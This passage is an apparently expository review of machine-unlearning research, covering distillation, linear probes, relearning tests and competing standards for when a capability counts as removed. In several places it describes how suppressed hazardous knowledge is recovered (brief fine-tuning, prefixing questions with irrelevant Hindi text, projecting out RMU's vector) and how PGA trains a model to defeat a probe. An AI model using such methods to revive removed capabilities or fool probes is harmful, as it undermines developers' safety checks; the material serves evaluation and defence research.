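I(S; Y) ≤ I(O; Y),

where I is mutual information. Editing a model has no such limit, because the edited weights start as θ and can keep anything the edit doesn't destroy. If the outputs reveal nothing about the fact, the student can't know it either.

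A student can still learn some of the removed capability, though, because it usually trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. An unlearned teacher may still give the right answer a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones. Distillation can therefore make unlearning durable only if the unlearning already works well on the teacher's outputs.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Their method, UNDO, sets its weights to

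(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ now stands for the unlearned weights, N is random noise, and α and β control the damage. It then repairs the copy by distillation. More damage made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing power.

UNDO's results were less convincing on hazardous knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, it slowed relearning of the WMDP topics but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. They also set α = 0.25 and β = 0, which only shrinks every weight to three-quarters of its size. Multiplying by 4/3 would reverse that exactly, so any lasting removal had to come from the training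 afterwards.

### How much of the speed is residue?

Marosi and Antal's experiments roughly separate general competence from what is left of the skill. The middle column compares a model never trained on the skill with a blank network, so it measures the benefit of general competence. The last column measures the further benefit of having once had the skill.

| Skill | Data a never-trained model needs, relative to a blank network | Savings after removal |
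|---|---|---|
| Replying to check | 0.1–0.8% | 0.05–0.2 |
| Closing rings in molecules | 2–3% | 0.09–0.25 |
| Verb agreement | 1.8–2.6% | 0.4–1.25 |

For ring closure, general competence reduces the data needed by a factor of about 33 to 50, and what remains of the skill reduces it by a factor of 4 to 11. General competence has the larger effect for all three skills. The two columns can't simply be multiplied, because the savings figures are measured from the starting score of the model with the skill removed.

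General competence gives a model almost no help with arbitrary held-out facts, such as the random birthdays in Deeb and Roger's control experiment. Nearly all of any recovery of these facts must therefore come from what unlearning left in the weights.

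## What do probes find after removal, and what does that show?

Relearning changes the weights of the model under test, so it can add knowledge as well as reveal it. To test the edited model without changing its weights, the tester can fit a linear probe to activations recorded at one layer. For each of K possible labels, the probe computes a score wₖ · h + bₖ, where h is the activation vector, and it predicts the label with the highest score. The tester has to measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that weren't used for fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

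The model's own readout also takes dot products with the activation, but earlier training fixed its weights. Its accuracy shows whether the rest of the network currently gets the information. A refitted probe shows whether any linear readout at that layer could get it, so a rotation can ruin the model's own readout without affecting the probe. If the model scores zero and the probe scores high, the information may have survived but no longer reach the output, or the probe may have learned something from its training examples that the model never knew.

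### Features that outlast their readout

An image classifier's last layer is a linear readout, so we can compare it with a newly fitted linear probe on the same activations. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* after making classifiers forget whole classes of pictures. Each cell of the table gives the model's own accuracy on the forgotten classes, followed by the new probe's accuracy.

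| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% / 94.0% | 74.4% / 75.0% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Trained on random labels | 0% / 92.5% | 0% / 79.0% | 1.0% / 57.8% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0% / 67.1% | 0% / 67.2% | 0% / 54.7% |
| Projection | 0% / 61.8% | 0% / 67.0% | 59.0% / 63.6% |
| Retrained without the classes | 0% / 77.4% | 0% / 85.2% | 0% / 30.4% |

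The random-label model never classifies the forgotten CIFAR-10 class correctly, yet a probe on its last layer is almost as accurate as the original model. Gao and colleagues explain this using *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in classifier training. Each class's activations cluster around their mean, and the readout weights for that class point towards the mean. After unlearning, the weights still pointed towards the class means for the retained classes but not for the forgotten one.

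Breaking that match is enough to produce a perfect forgetting score. In the ideal case with ten classes, the weight vectors have length one and any two of them have a dot product of −1/9. A picture of an airplane scores 1 for "airplane" and −1/9 for every other class. Reversing the airplane weights changes no activations, but it lowers the picture's airplane score to −1, so the model never labels it "airplane". A picture of a dog still scores 1 for "dog", and its airplane score rises only from −1/9 to 1/9. Gao and colleagues obtained similar forgetting and retention in experiments that applied existing unlearning methods to the last layer alone.

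However, the bottom row of the table shows that a probe reached 77.4% accuracy even on a model that had never trained on the CIFAR-10 class, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The model's features for the other nine classes were evidently good enough to distinguish the tenth, which the probe learned from its own labelled pictures. A score of 77% after unlearning is therefore no evidence that the model retained anything about the class.

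On CIFAR-10, the random-label model's probe score was about 15 points above this baseline, while the scores for gradient ascent and projection were below it. On CIFAR-100, even the original model scored below the baseline, which may partly be noise because each class has only 100 test pictures. The evidence for hidden features is stronger when a model forgets several classes at once. In all three of those tests, every method's probe score was 1 to 33 points above the baseline.

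The projection method removes the directions that the forgotten pictures occupy, so it is the method here closest to deletion rather than gradient-based training. It had the lowest probe score of the seven methods in both one-class tests in the table. But with more classes to forget, it failed to suppress even the model's output, which was still 57.4% accurate on three CIFAR-10 classes and 59.0% accurate on the 20 Tiny ImageNet classes.

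As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose fixing each class's readout weights at that class's mean activation. Unlearning then can't succeed by moving the weights away from the mean, so it has to change the features. This greatly lowered the probe's accuracy on forgotten classes while accuracy on the others stayed high. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found the same weakness in larger experiments, where the leading methods either damaged the model's features in general or changed little except the last layer.

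### Putting the old features back

A probe adds a new readout to the edited model. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, instead kept the edited model's later layers and gave them features from the original model. They applied 12 unlearning methods to an image transformer, using sparse autoencoders to find the features that identify the forgotten class. For each test picture, they changed every such feature in the unlearned model from its current value f to

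f + 10(f₀ − f),

where f₀ is the feature's value in the original model for the same picture. If the model then named the forgotten class, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it.

Most methods failed this test. After random-label training to forget birds, accuracy on birds went from 0% to 100%. A model retrained without the bird pictures went from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Retraining had started from a network pretrained on a huge collection of labelled photographs, so this model had very likely already learned about birds and could not serve as a baseline that had never been trained on them.

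The formula makes both high and low scores hard to interpret. The original model has already recognised the bird, and the correction passes that result on at ten times its normal strength. A high score therefore shows that the later layers still respond to bird features, but the edited model might no longer be able to compute those features itself.

The score can be low even when the features are fully intact. If an edit changes only the last layer, f equals f₀ at every earlier layer, so the correction is zero and accuracy does not change, even though a linear probe would easily recover the class. EU-K, which resets the last K layers and retrains them on the retained classes, was the only method that stayed at 0% throughout. Jang, Lee and colleagues present this as effective deletion. But if the tested layers came before the reset ones, the test could not have restored any accuracy, however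 much of the class those layers still encoded.

### Comparing whole layers

Other researchers compare all the activations at a layer before and after unlearning, without choosing a label to predict. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, use four such measures. One is the cosine between the first principal directions of the original and edited activations, and another is how far the average activation has moved along that direction. A third, Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. The fourth is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, with the centred activations as the rows of X before the edit and Y after it,

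CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

It is 1 if the two sets have the same geometry and 0 if they are unrelated.

These measures did distinguish two kinds of forgetting that both appeared as a drop in accuracy. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to apply 100 consecutive forgetting requests to the language model Yi-6B. At a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and further training on that set raised it to 80.0%. At six times that learning rate, accuracy fell to zero and reached only 2.1% after the same retraining. CKA stayed near 1 under gentle settings but fell sharply in the deep layers under aggressive ones and never fully recovered.

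However, the second model's accuracy on the material it was meant to retain also fell to zero, and stayed below 2% after retraining. Developers want a model to permanently lose only the target, which the 2026 version of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* calls exceptionally challenging. It reports one case that seems to qualify.

Whole-layer measures can easily miss such cases, because a narrow capability may account for little of the activation's variance. Suppose the formality feature c in the toy activation (s, c, 0) has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to the skill s. Deleting s completely lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.994. Rotating s into the third coordinate leaves CKA at exactly 1, even though the old readout no longer picks up s. The first principal direction is c's axis in all three cases, so its cosine doesn't change either. High similarity therefore shows that the layer as a whole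 is undamaged, but not whether a single fact is still present.

### What the input gives away

A probe for a particular label avoids that problem, but the input must not reveal the label. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, a set of tests for models that should stop using outdated functions from programming libraries. The paper applies four methods to code models of around 7 billion parameters: fine-tuning, gradient ascent with a retain loss, ReLearn, and a variant of the task-vector method. At every checkpoint, linear probes distinguished outdated from current usage about as well as they did in the base model.

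If the text given to the model contains the function call, the function's name is enough to tell the two apart, so a probe might do just as well on a model that had never seen the library. The benchmark's fine-tuning result is better evidence that the knowledge survived. After a small amount of recovery training, models from two families again wrote outdated calls for two libraries.

Pimentel and colleagues put the general objection in terms of information theory in 2020. An activation h is computed from the input x, so for any label Y,

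I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y),

where I is mutual information. No layer can contain more information about the label than the input does. A network with random weights usually maps different inputs to different activations, so it loses almost none of that information. A sufficiently powerful probe, with enough training data, could therefore do as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Its accuracy would show only that the task can be learned from the input.

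Limiting the power of the probe makes the question meaningful again. The theory of *usable information*, also from 2020, defines the information that a chosen family V of predictors can extract as

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach without the activation, and H_V(Y | h) is the lowest they can reach with it. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network computes. Suppose the input is two independent numbers a and b, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. A linear predictor given a and b can do no better than chance, but once a layer has computed ab, a linear predictor can recover the label perfectly. Linear guardedness means that the usable information for linear predictors is zero.

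A linear probe can show that the network has done some useful processing, provided that the tester also measures how well the probe does without that processing. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed one such check, the *control task*. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the labels. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both tasks is probably too powerful to reveal much about the network.

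### A probe for memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used several checks of this kind when they probed models for memorised text. Pythia-70M, a small language model, can recite common passages such as the opening of the MIT software licence. They paired each passage with a paraphrase in the same style that the model couldn't recite. They then fitted a probe to distinguish memorised passages from paraphrases and tested it on a pair left out of the fitting. The probe can succeed on that pair only by detecting something that memorised passages have in common.

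The memorised passages might share some quirk of wording, so the researchers also measured how well a probe could distinguish one set of paraphrases from another, and subtracted this accuracy from the main result. The difference averaged 0.323 over the layers of Pythia-70M, and 0.188 in a copy of the network with random weights, which had memorised nothing. More than half of the average effect therefore came from differences in the text rather than from memorisation.

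The pattern across layers suggests that the later layers encode something learned in training. In the untrained network, the difference was largest in the first layer and had vanished by the last. In the trained network, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth of six layers and was still 0.241 in the last. But wording may explain part of the result even in those later layers, because the probe's accuracy reached 0.99 on ordinary pairs but ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across layers on pairs with matched vocabulary.

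The best-controlled result comes from a much smaller network. Rupa and Andy trained one copy to memorise nine strings and another, the teacher, never to memorise them. They then trained the first copy to imitate the teacher's outputs. The first copy's probability of reciting a memorised string fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, but a probe still detected memorisation with 92.2% accuracy, compared with at most 66.1% in the teacher. Because the teacher was never trained to memorise the strings, most of this difference must come from the first copy's earlier training. The result also fits the earlier finding that imitation works much better in a fresh network than in one that starts from the old weights.

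Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and training to say "I don't know" also left the probe's accuracy in Pythia-70M's last layer almost unchanged, at 0.857 to 0.929, compared with 0.929 before. The test used only seven pairs, so the difference between 0.929 and 0.857 is 13 right out of 14 versus 12, and the comparison can't detect small effects.

### Pushing a probe below chance

Rupa and Andy's own method, Probe-Geometry Alignment (PGA), trains a model to defeat the probe. At each chosen layer, let ŵ be the probe's direction, and let h and h′ be the activations for a memorised passage and its paraphrase. The loss is

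L = L_retain + λ · average of (ŵ · (h − h′))².

The method penalises only the difference along ŵ and does not constrain the rest of the activation. The probe's direction shifts as the model changes, so the method refits the probe every 25 steps. In Pythia-70M, training this way made each token of the memorised passages about 26 times less likely on average, while perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 216.

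When the researchers fitted a new probe to the last layer, it got every held-out passage wrong. With two possible labels, a probe with no information would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of zero does not prove complete erasure, though an auditor who expected surviving knowledge to produce a high score might think it does. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, as with the toy readout after a rotation of more than 90 degrees. In the small network, reversing the answers raises accuracy from 0.189 to 0.811.

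Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy. This correction needs its own baseline, because an accuracy that falls below 0.5 by chance becomes a score above 0.5. In their simulations with seven pairs, a probe with no information had an average corrected score of 0.656.

They interpret the reversed probe as a sign that the memorised passages are still encoded, with the direction flipped. The way they tested the probe could also explain the result. Suppose PGA has made the average difference between memorised passages and paraphrases zero, and the differences for three pairs along some direction are 3, −1 and −2. A probe fitted to the last two pairs learns that memorised passages have lower values, so it gets the first pair wrong. A probe fitted to the first and third learns that they have higher values, so it gets the second wrong,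 and one fitted to the first and second gets the third wrong for the same reason. The probe fails every time, even though the differences have no consistent sign, because each difference must cancel the sum of the other two.

Something like this could happen if PGA was trained and tested on the same passages, as seems to be the case. The reversed answers would then reflect how the edit balanced those particular passages, rather than a general mark of memorisation. Testing the reversed probe on memorised passages that were not used to train PGA would help decide between the explanations.

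The edits themselves leave detectable traces. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* shows that a simple classifier can tell with over 90% accuracy whether a language model has undergone unlearning, even from its answers to questions unrelated to what was removed. The traces also appear in the intermediate activations. RMU, for instance, adds a large vector when the text is hazardous, so a probe for hazardous topics could easily become more accurate after removal.

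### Decodable and used

A model may encode a property without using it. Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021 to test for this. They deleted the directions that a probe found and measured how the model's output changed, using deletion of the same number of random directions as a control. They found that how easily a probe could decode a property did not predict how much the model relied on it.

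Rupa and Andy ran a similar test on Pythia-70M before any unlearning. Deleting the probe's direction at the fourth layer lowered the memorisation signal there from 0.643 to 0.161. But the model recited the passages almost as well as before, and the average probability of each token fell by at most 11%. This suggests that the recitation mostly didn't come from the signal the probe had found. The evidence isn't conclusive, because part of the signal came back in later layers, which may have recomputed it from other directions.

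If the model hardly uses this direction, it is surprising that PGA reduced recitation so much by constraining the same kind of direction. Training must have changed other things too, since the loss determines only one number per layer for each pair and the optimiser can adjust many weights to reach it. The drop in recitation therefore isn't evidence that the probe found the mechanism behind it.

Amnesic probing can't be applied directly to a model that has already lost the behaviour, because there is no behaviour left for deleting a direction to reduce. Instead, the test has to reconnect the direction to the output and check whether the behaviour returns. Samanta and colleagues did this in their small network when they restored the bias. Refitting a classifier's last layer is similar, but it uses labelled examples, so it needs a never-trained model for comparison.

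For hazardous knowledge, the most useful label to probe for is the correct answer to a question, since the question reveals the topic but usually not the answer. Fitting the probe on some facts and scoring it on unrelated ones prevents it from learning the tested answers from its training examples. The probe could still learn superficial clues, such as the tendency Sondej and Yang noticed for the longest option to be right. The same probe on a model trained without the hazardous material would also pick up these clues, so only accuracy above that baseline would suggest that the edited model had kept the facts. Reconnecting the direction would then show whether the model could use them.

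### When a probe finds nothing

A low score is also hard to interpret, because linear probes miss nonlinear traces, as both MANCE and the small network of Samanta and colleagues showed. Another example is a version of PGA that constrains the average activation over all positions in the text. At the third layer, it reduced a new linear probe's corrected accuracy to 0.548, no better than chance, but the strongest of several nonlinear classifiers still reached 0.789. Picking the strongest inflates that figure somewhat.

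A probe may also miss information that remains at positions it doesn't read. The original version of PGA constrained only the last position. When an attacker averaged the activations over all positions, a linear probe reached 0.914 to 0.955 in the middle layers.

A more basic limitation is that a probe reads activations, while a fact is stored in the weights and shows up in activations only when some input makes the model retrieve it. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods by rewording the WMDP biology questions, and used probes to examine two of the methods in more detail. Each probe's task was to predict the correct answer from the residual stream of Zephyr-7B.

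Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), one of the two methods, reduced the model's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. When the researchers put irrelevant Hindi text in front of each question, accuracy rose to 57.3%. The probes also recovered the answers well with the Hindi text, but not without it. The weights were the same in both cases, so the knowledge was still in the model, but the plain questions did not trigger its retrieval. A tester who probed the model only on plain questions would have missed it.

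After RMU, the probes found nothing meaningful, and none of the rewordings helped much. Jang, Hossain and colleagues describe this as robust removal. But an RMU version of the same model had regained most of its lost biology score after a little harmless fine-tuning, and also after researchers projected out a single vector. RMU's added vector presumably disrupts the later layers before they can work out the answer, so the activations contain no answer for a probe to find. Probing the model again after projecting out that vector would be a better test.

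Scoring outputs can mislead in a similar way. Only 40% of the RMU model's responses were a single letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers scored the rest as guesses, at 25% each, which pulled the overall score down to about 30%.

### When probing and relearning disagree

Probing and relearning can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked both in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two symbols, then four, and so on until there are 16 tokens. Each symbol has six interchangeable expansions. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on sentences that used only three of each symbol's six expansions, without any loss that penalised the other three.

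The share of missing expansions in the models' output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero. To test whether the models still understood them, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the hidden symbol from the activations. They trained the probe only on sentences with the retained expansions, then tested it on sentences that contained a missing one. The probe therefore could not learn the missing expansions from its own training data, a problem the image experiments had not ruled out.

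The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% after the behaviour had gone, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. The time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to lose the representation was proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate three times lower, suppression took three times as long and the loss of the representation took nine times as long.

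Luo and colleagues explain this by how the weight changes add up. Their optimiser takes steps of roughly size η regardless of the gradient's size. After t steps, the weights have moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if they point in random directions, because random steps partly cancel. Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. So a consistent push seems to suppress the behaviour, while random drift slowly wears away the representation. When they added a pull towards the original weights, which limits drift, the behaviour disappeared just as fast but the representation could last for the whole run.

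They then took models from different points in the fine-tuning and retrained them on the full language. Models that had been fine-tuned for longer needed more steps to return to using the missing expansions at nearly the original rate. The number of steps began to rise while the probe's accuracy was still near 100%. Further fine-tuning had made the missing expansions less likely, so retraining had more suppression to undo even though the representation was intact. Slower recovery therefore doesn't imply that less of the knowledge is left.

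The two tests disagreed sharply at the lowest level of the grammar, which governs how pairs of neighbouring tokens form. Models always took longer to relearn this level than a network with random weights took to learn it, even when the probe could still read the symbols almost perfectly. A relearning test alone would have suggested that nothing useful was left. At the three higher levels, models with intact representations relearned much faster than a random network learned, but by the end of fine-tuning they kept this advantage only at the highest level.

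These relearning results come from a single run, and the comparison with a random network favors the fine-tuned models because they had already learned the rest of the language. A model trained from the start on only the retained expansions would be a better baseline.

The disagreement was smaller in a more natural setting. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Within 100 steps it no longer wrote French well, but its activations still differed between normal and scrambled French sentences beyond that point. If training on French resumed during this interval, the model recovered the language immediately. Relearning was much slower once the difference in activations had begun to fade.

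## Does a capability count as removed if its information survives?

Luo and colleagues' bilingual model stopped writing French after well under 100 steps of English-only training, but for some time afterwards it could recover French immediately. Researchers use "removed" in several senses, and whether French counts as removed during that period depends on which sense is meant.

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intended. *Removal-intended* methods, such as gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, are meant to eliminate the knowledge from the weights. *Suppression-intended* methods, such as RMU and training the model to refuse, are meant only to keep the knowledge out of the output, even if the model still encodes it.

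The survey concludes that gradient ascent suppresses information rather than removing it. Some of the evidence comes from models trained to forget certain invented authors. After unlearning, the activations for questions about the forgotten authors formed a separate cluster, while those for retained authors and for authors the model had never seen stayed close together. If the model had truly forgotten an author, it should have treated that author like one it had never seen. When researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question, the model couldn't answer the ordinary one either, as if the forgotten author's name had suppressed both answers.

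A method's intended effect also doesn't reliably predict how durable the result will be. In the chess models, the effect of gradient ascent wore off after training on other positions. The most durable result in the relearning tests came from MLP Breaking with CIR, which would count as suppression in the survey's split because it redirects activations. A standard for removal therefore has to be applied to the edited model, regardless of the method's intended effect.

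### Four standards and five models

Four standards are in use:

- The *information standard* requires that nobody can recover anything about the target from the model.
- The *equivalence standard* requires that the model be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the target.
- The *cost standard* requires that recovery be expensive for a stated adversary.
- The *access standard* requires that users of the deployed system cannot reach the capability.

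Five variations on the toy example show where they disagree. The skill is spotting security holes in code, and the verdict s is the first coordinate of the activation h = (s, c, 0).

- **Known rotation:** The developer rotates s into the unused third coordinate and keeps the matrix.
- **Lost rotation:** The developer does the same, then destroys the matrix and every copy of the original weights. Anyone with labelled examples of secure and insecure code could still fit a probe.
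- **Recomputation:** The developer deletes s at one layer, but a later layer works it out again from the code in the prompt.
- **Fast learner:** The model never trained on security holes, but it learns to spot them within a few steps of fine-tuning.
- **Recogniser:** The model can't name the faulty line in a program, but it answers correctly when someone asks about each line in turn.

The table shows whether the skill counts as present or absent. The cost column assumes an attacker who has the edited weights, and the access column assumes a hosted model that users can only prompt.

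| Model | Information | Equivalence | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rotation | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Lost rotation | Present | Present | Depends on the price of labels | Absent |
| Recomputation | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Fast learner | Often present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Recogniser | Present | Present, unless the never-trained model recognises the answers too | Present if candidate answers are cheap | Present if users can ask yes-or-no questions |

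### Leaving nothing to recover

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, hold that after successful unlearning, nobody should be able to extract any information about the forget set from the model. The great attraction of this standard is that it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Let Y be the forgotten fact, θ the edited weights and A anything an attacker computes from them. If the attacker has no other source of information about Y, then

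I(A; Y) ≤ I(θ; Y),

where I is mutual information. When the right side is zero, no attack does better than guessing. A model that survives a relearning test has only survived the attacks that someone tried.

To measure what is left, Goel and colleagues compare the original model's activations B with the edited model's activations U for the same inputs. They divide the information in B about a label Y into two parts:

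I(Y; B) = I_unique + I_shared.

I_unique is in B but not in U, so unlearning has removed it. I_shared is in both, and they call it *residual knowledge*. They estimate it by training a linear probe on each model and forcing the two probes to make the same predictions. Because the estimate is a lower bound, a high value reliably shows that knowledge remains, but knowledge may also remain when the value is low. Cai and colleagues' definition of deletion is a narrower, linear version of this standard.

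Both rotations fail the information standard because a rotation preserves all mutual information. The recomputation model has no information about s at the edited layer but has all of it a few layers later, so testing one layer can't establish that the model meets the standard.

The fast learner is a harder case for this view because a probe can succeed even on a model that never trained on the target, as Gao and colleagues found. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for making image classifiers forget one class at a time. It compares SalUn, which updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, with versions that update random weights or all of them. On CIFAR-10, all three versions left the class about 52 percentage points more recoverable from the network's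 features than retraining without it did. On CIFAR-100, they came close to the retrained network, but only because the class was also largely recoverable from that network. A standard of zero information would therefore rule out even a network that had never seen a picture of the class.

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) shows where in a network this happens. A CIFAR-10 classifier was retrained without one class. Its layers were then frozen up to some depth, and the rest were trained to separate pictures of that class from all others. The separation was incomplete only when the frozen part reached the last two layers. Accuracy was measured on the training pictures, so it probably overstates how well new pictures could be separated using the earlier layers.

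The best reply is to subtract a baseline and count only the information that a never-trained model lacks. This works, but it makes the information standard a form of the equivalence standard. Arbitrary facts, such as randomly generated birthdays, need no baseline because the right target is zero information.

### Matching a model that never learned

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the equivalence standard. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training is partly random, so it produces a probability distribution over models. Unlearning is exact if the edited model has the same distribution as a model trained on D without F. It is approximate if

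Dist(edited model, retrained model) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some distance between the two distributions and τ is a tolerance.

The argument for comparing an edited model with a retrained one is that the comparison specifies how much the edited model should still know. A retrained model may answer a question about a deleted document correctly because the same fact appears elsewhere in the data, or it may invent an answer. A model that refuses every question on the subject would get a perfect score on a test of forgetting but would differ from the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues therefore describe WMDP as a test of suppression and LUNAR as a form of alignment.

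They accept that unlearning can require removing harmless abilities, which many developers would dislike. Suppose a company trained its model on mathematical solutions copied from a competitor's model without permission. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, unlearning has to remove that improvement, and making the model refuse to solve those particular problems would not be enough.

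For dangerous skills, the standard can be too weak. The fast learner passes by definition, even though an attacker could teach it to find security holes almost immediately. Yoon and colleagues could reply that unlearning means removing the influence of particular data, not limiting what a model can do or learn. The standard can also be too strict. The largest DETER model was much harder to teach medicine than a filtered model, so it isn't equivalent to one, but a developer worried about misuse would prefer the DETER model.

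A more serious difficulty is that capabilities rarely come with a precise forget set. "How to make a bomb" might mean only step-by-step instructions or include a good deal of chemistry. As the medical filtering experiments showed, the choice of never-trained baseline can greatly change the result. When a capability has no precise forget set, Yoon and colleagues would call removing it suppression or alignment and judge it by other criteria. When there is a forget set but retraining costs too much, they suggest a stated substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the data was introduced. This approach keeps the terms clear, but a developer with a hazardous model still needs another standard.

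If the distance Dist compares only answers to prompts, either rotation could pass, as long as the rotated model's mistakes resemble those of a never-trained one. The distillation experiments on Korean showed that models with similar outputs can relearn at very different speeds. Yoon and colleagues recommend adding recovery tests and comparing the results with the retrained model's, a test both rotations should fail.

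### Making recovery expensive

Proud and Fram begin with the observation that an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch. No edit to the weights can make recovery impossible, so they aim to make it as expensive as they can without destroying useful skills. Leaving aside the rounding of weights, their condition is

max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ,

where θ is the edited model, a is an attack within a budget B, f is a way of asking the question, and M_f is the resulting score. The maximum covers every attack within the budget and every way of asking. A separate limit applies to damage elsewhere. The recogniser fails because yes-or-no questions are one of the ways of asking, and the known rotation fails because undoing it takes one matrix multiplication.

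Whether the lost rotation meets the cost standard depends on how hard it is to get labelled examples. An attacker needs weights w′ such that w′ · (Qh) = s. Each labelled example gives one linear equation, so n examples with linearly independent activations determine the n entries of w′. For an activation with 4,096 entries, 4,096 examples would be enough, and the attacker doesn't need any of the original activations. Labelled examples of insecure code are easy to find. If each label required a laboratory experiment, the same rotation might meet the standard even though all the information survives.

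By the information standard, a rotation removes nothing, because the information survives. The capability could still count as removed for practical purposes, just as destroying the only key to an encrypted disk effectively erases its data. A rotation gives far weaker protection than encryption, but the number of examples needed to undo it measures how strong that protection is.

Judging removal by the effort needed to make a model perform a skill is a problem for models that learn quickly, because it treats them as having skills they never learned. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends that tests add as little new information to the model as possible. That is good advice for testing whether knowledge survived. But an attacker doesn't care whether fine-tuning revives an old skill or teaches a new one, so a test of how much effort an attacker needs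 should allow fine-tuning to teach the model new information.

A test of whether a capability was removed should not supply the attacker with the answers. Ren and colleagues discuss attacks that adjust a model's input vectors until it produces a chosen text, which can make a model output things it never learned. The attacker has to know the text in advance, so success is not evidence of what the model contains, and the attacker learns nothing new. For the same reason, the effort of recovering information from the model should be compared with the effort of getting it elsewhere. In the geography experiment, a much smaller model was just as good a source.

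A verdict under this standard can also become outdated, because cheaper computing or labelled data could make it affordable to attack a model that was previously too expensive to attack.

### Blocking the user

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model doesn't reproduce the unwanted knowledge under expected conditions of use. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) doubt that suppression can ever be perfect but suspect that it is often what interested parties really care about. The argument for the access standard is that outputs cause the harm. A filter also leaves the model's other abilities alone, and developers can update it when someone finds a gap.

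Under this standard, an unedited model behind a perfect filter counts as lacking the skill. Oddly, it counts as having the skill again if someone steals the weights, even though the weights haven't changed.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if, roughly, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They identify the model with the function that its weights compute, and treat filters and built-in instructions as background conditions, so on their account the filtered model still has the capability. They distinguish this from the question of what a user can do with the model. Defenders of the access standard can accept the distinction and reply that, for a hosted service, what users can do is what matters.

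A developer can't judge what users can do with a model from the information it contains alone. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has the recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain a step. The explanation may be harmless on its own, and the model may never have been given the recipe. No edit to the model's information about the recipe would prevent this, and filtering the request would require guessing the user's intent.

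### A readable label and a working skill

Many tests of removal measure whether a label can be recovered rather than whether the model still has the skill. In the toy example, an attacker who recovers s with a probe can detect the hole, but to write a program that exploits it, a model also has to work out what the hole allows, plan the attack and produce valid code.

Goel and colleagues label each input by whether it belongs to the forget set. If half the inputs do and a probe is right 90% of the time, then by Fano's inequality the activations carry at least 0.53 of the possible 1 bit about membership. That matters for privacy because it may reveal whose data a developer has used, but it doesn't answer questions about that person. Information about membership may still be a useful warning sign, because Goel and colleagues found that more residual knowledge was associated with greater vulnerability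 to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data.

A skill usually depends on many steps going right. Suppose a program works only if the model gets 50 independent choices right. A model that makes each choice correctly 99% of the time produces a working program 61% of the time. At 95% per choice, that falls to 8%. A probe could therefore have high accuracy at every step even if the model had almost lost the skill.

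Proud and Fram saw something similar when they removed Perl. They measured the log-probability the model assigned to correct Perl solutions and how many of its own programs worked. A fall of about 0.25 nats per token came with a 76–93% loss of Perl performance under RepNoise, a method that pushes activations towards random noise, but only an 8–15% loss under NPO. After they edited a single layer with RMU, the programs that failed were still recognisable as Perl, so a probe that detects Perl would probably have missed the damage.

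The recogniser also helps an attacker more with recovering a label than a skill. To find a capital city, the attacker can use it to check a short list of candidates. If a program involves 50 choices with two options each, there are about 10¹⁵ candidates, so recognising a correct program is little help in finding one unless the model can also judge unfinished programs.
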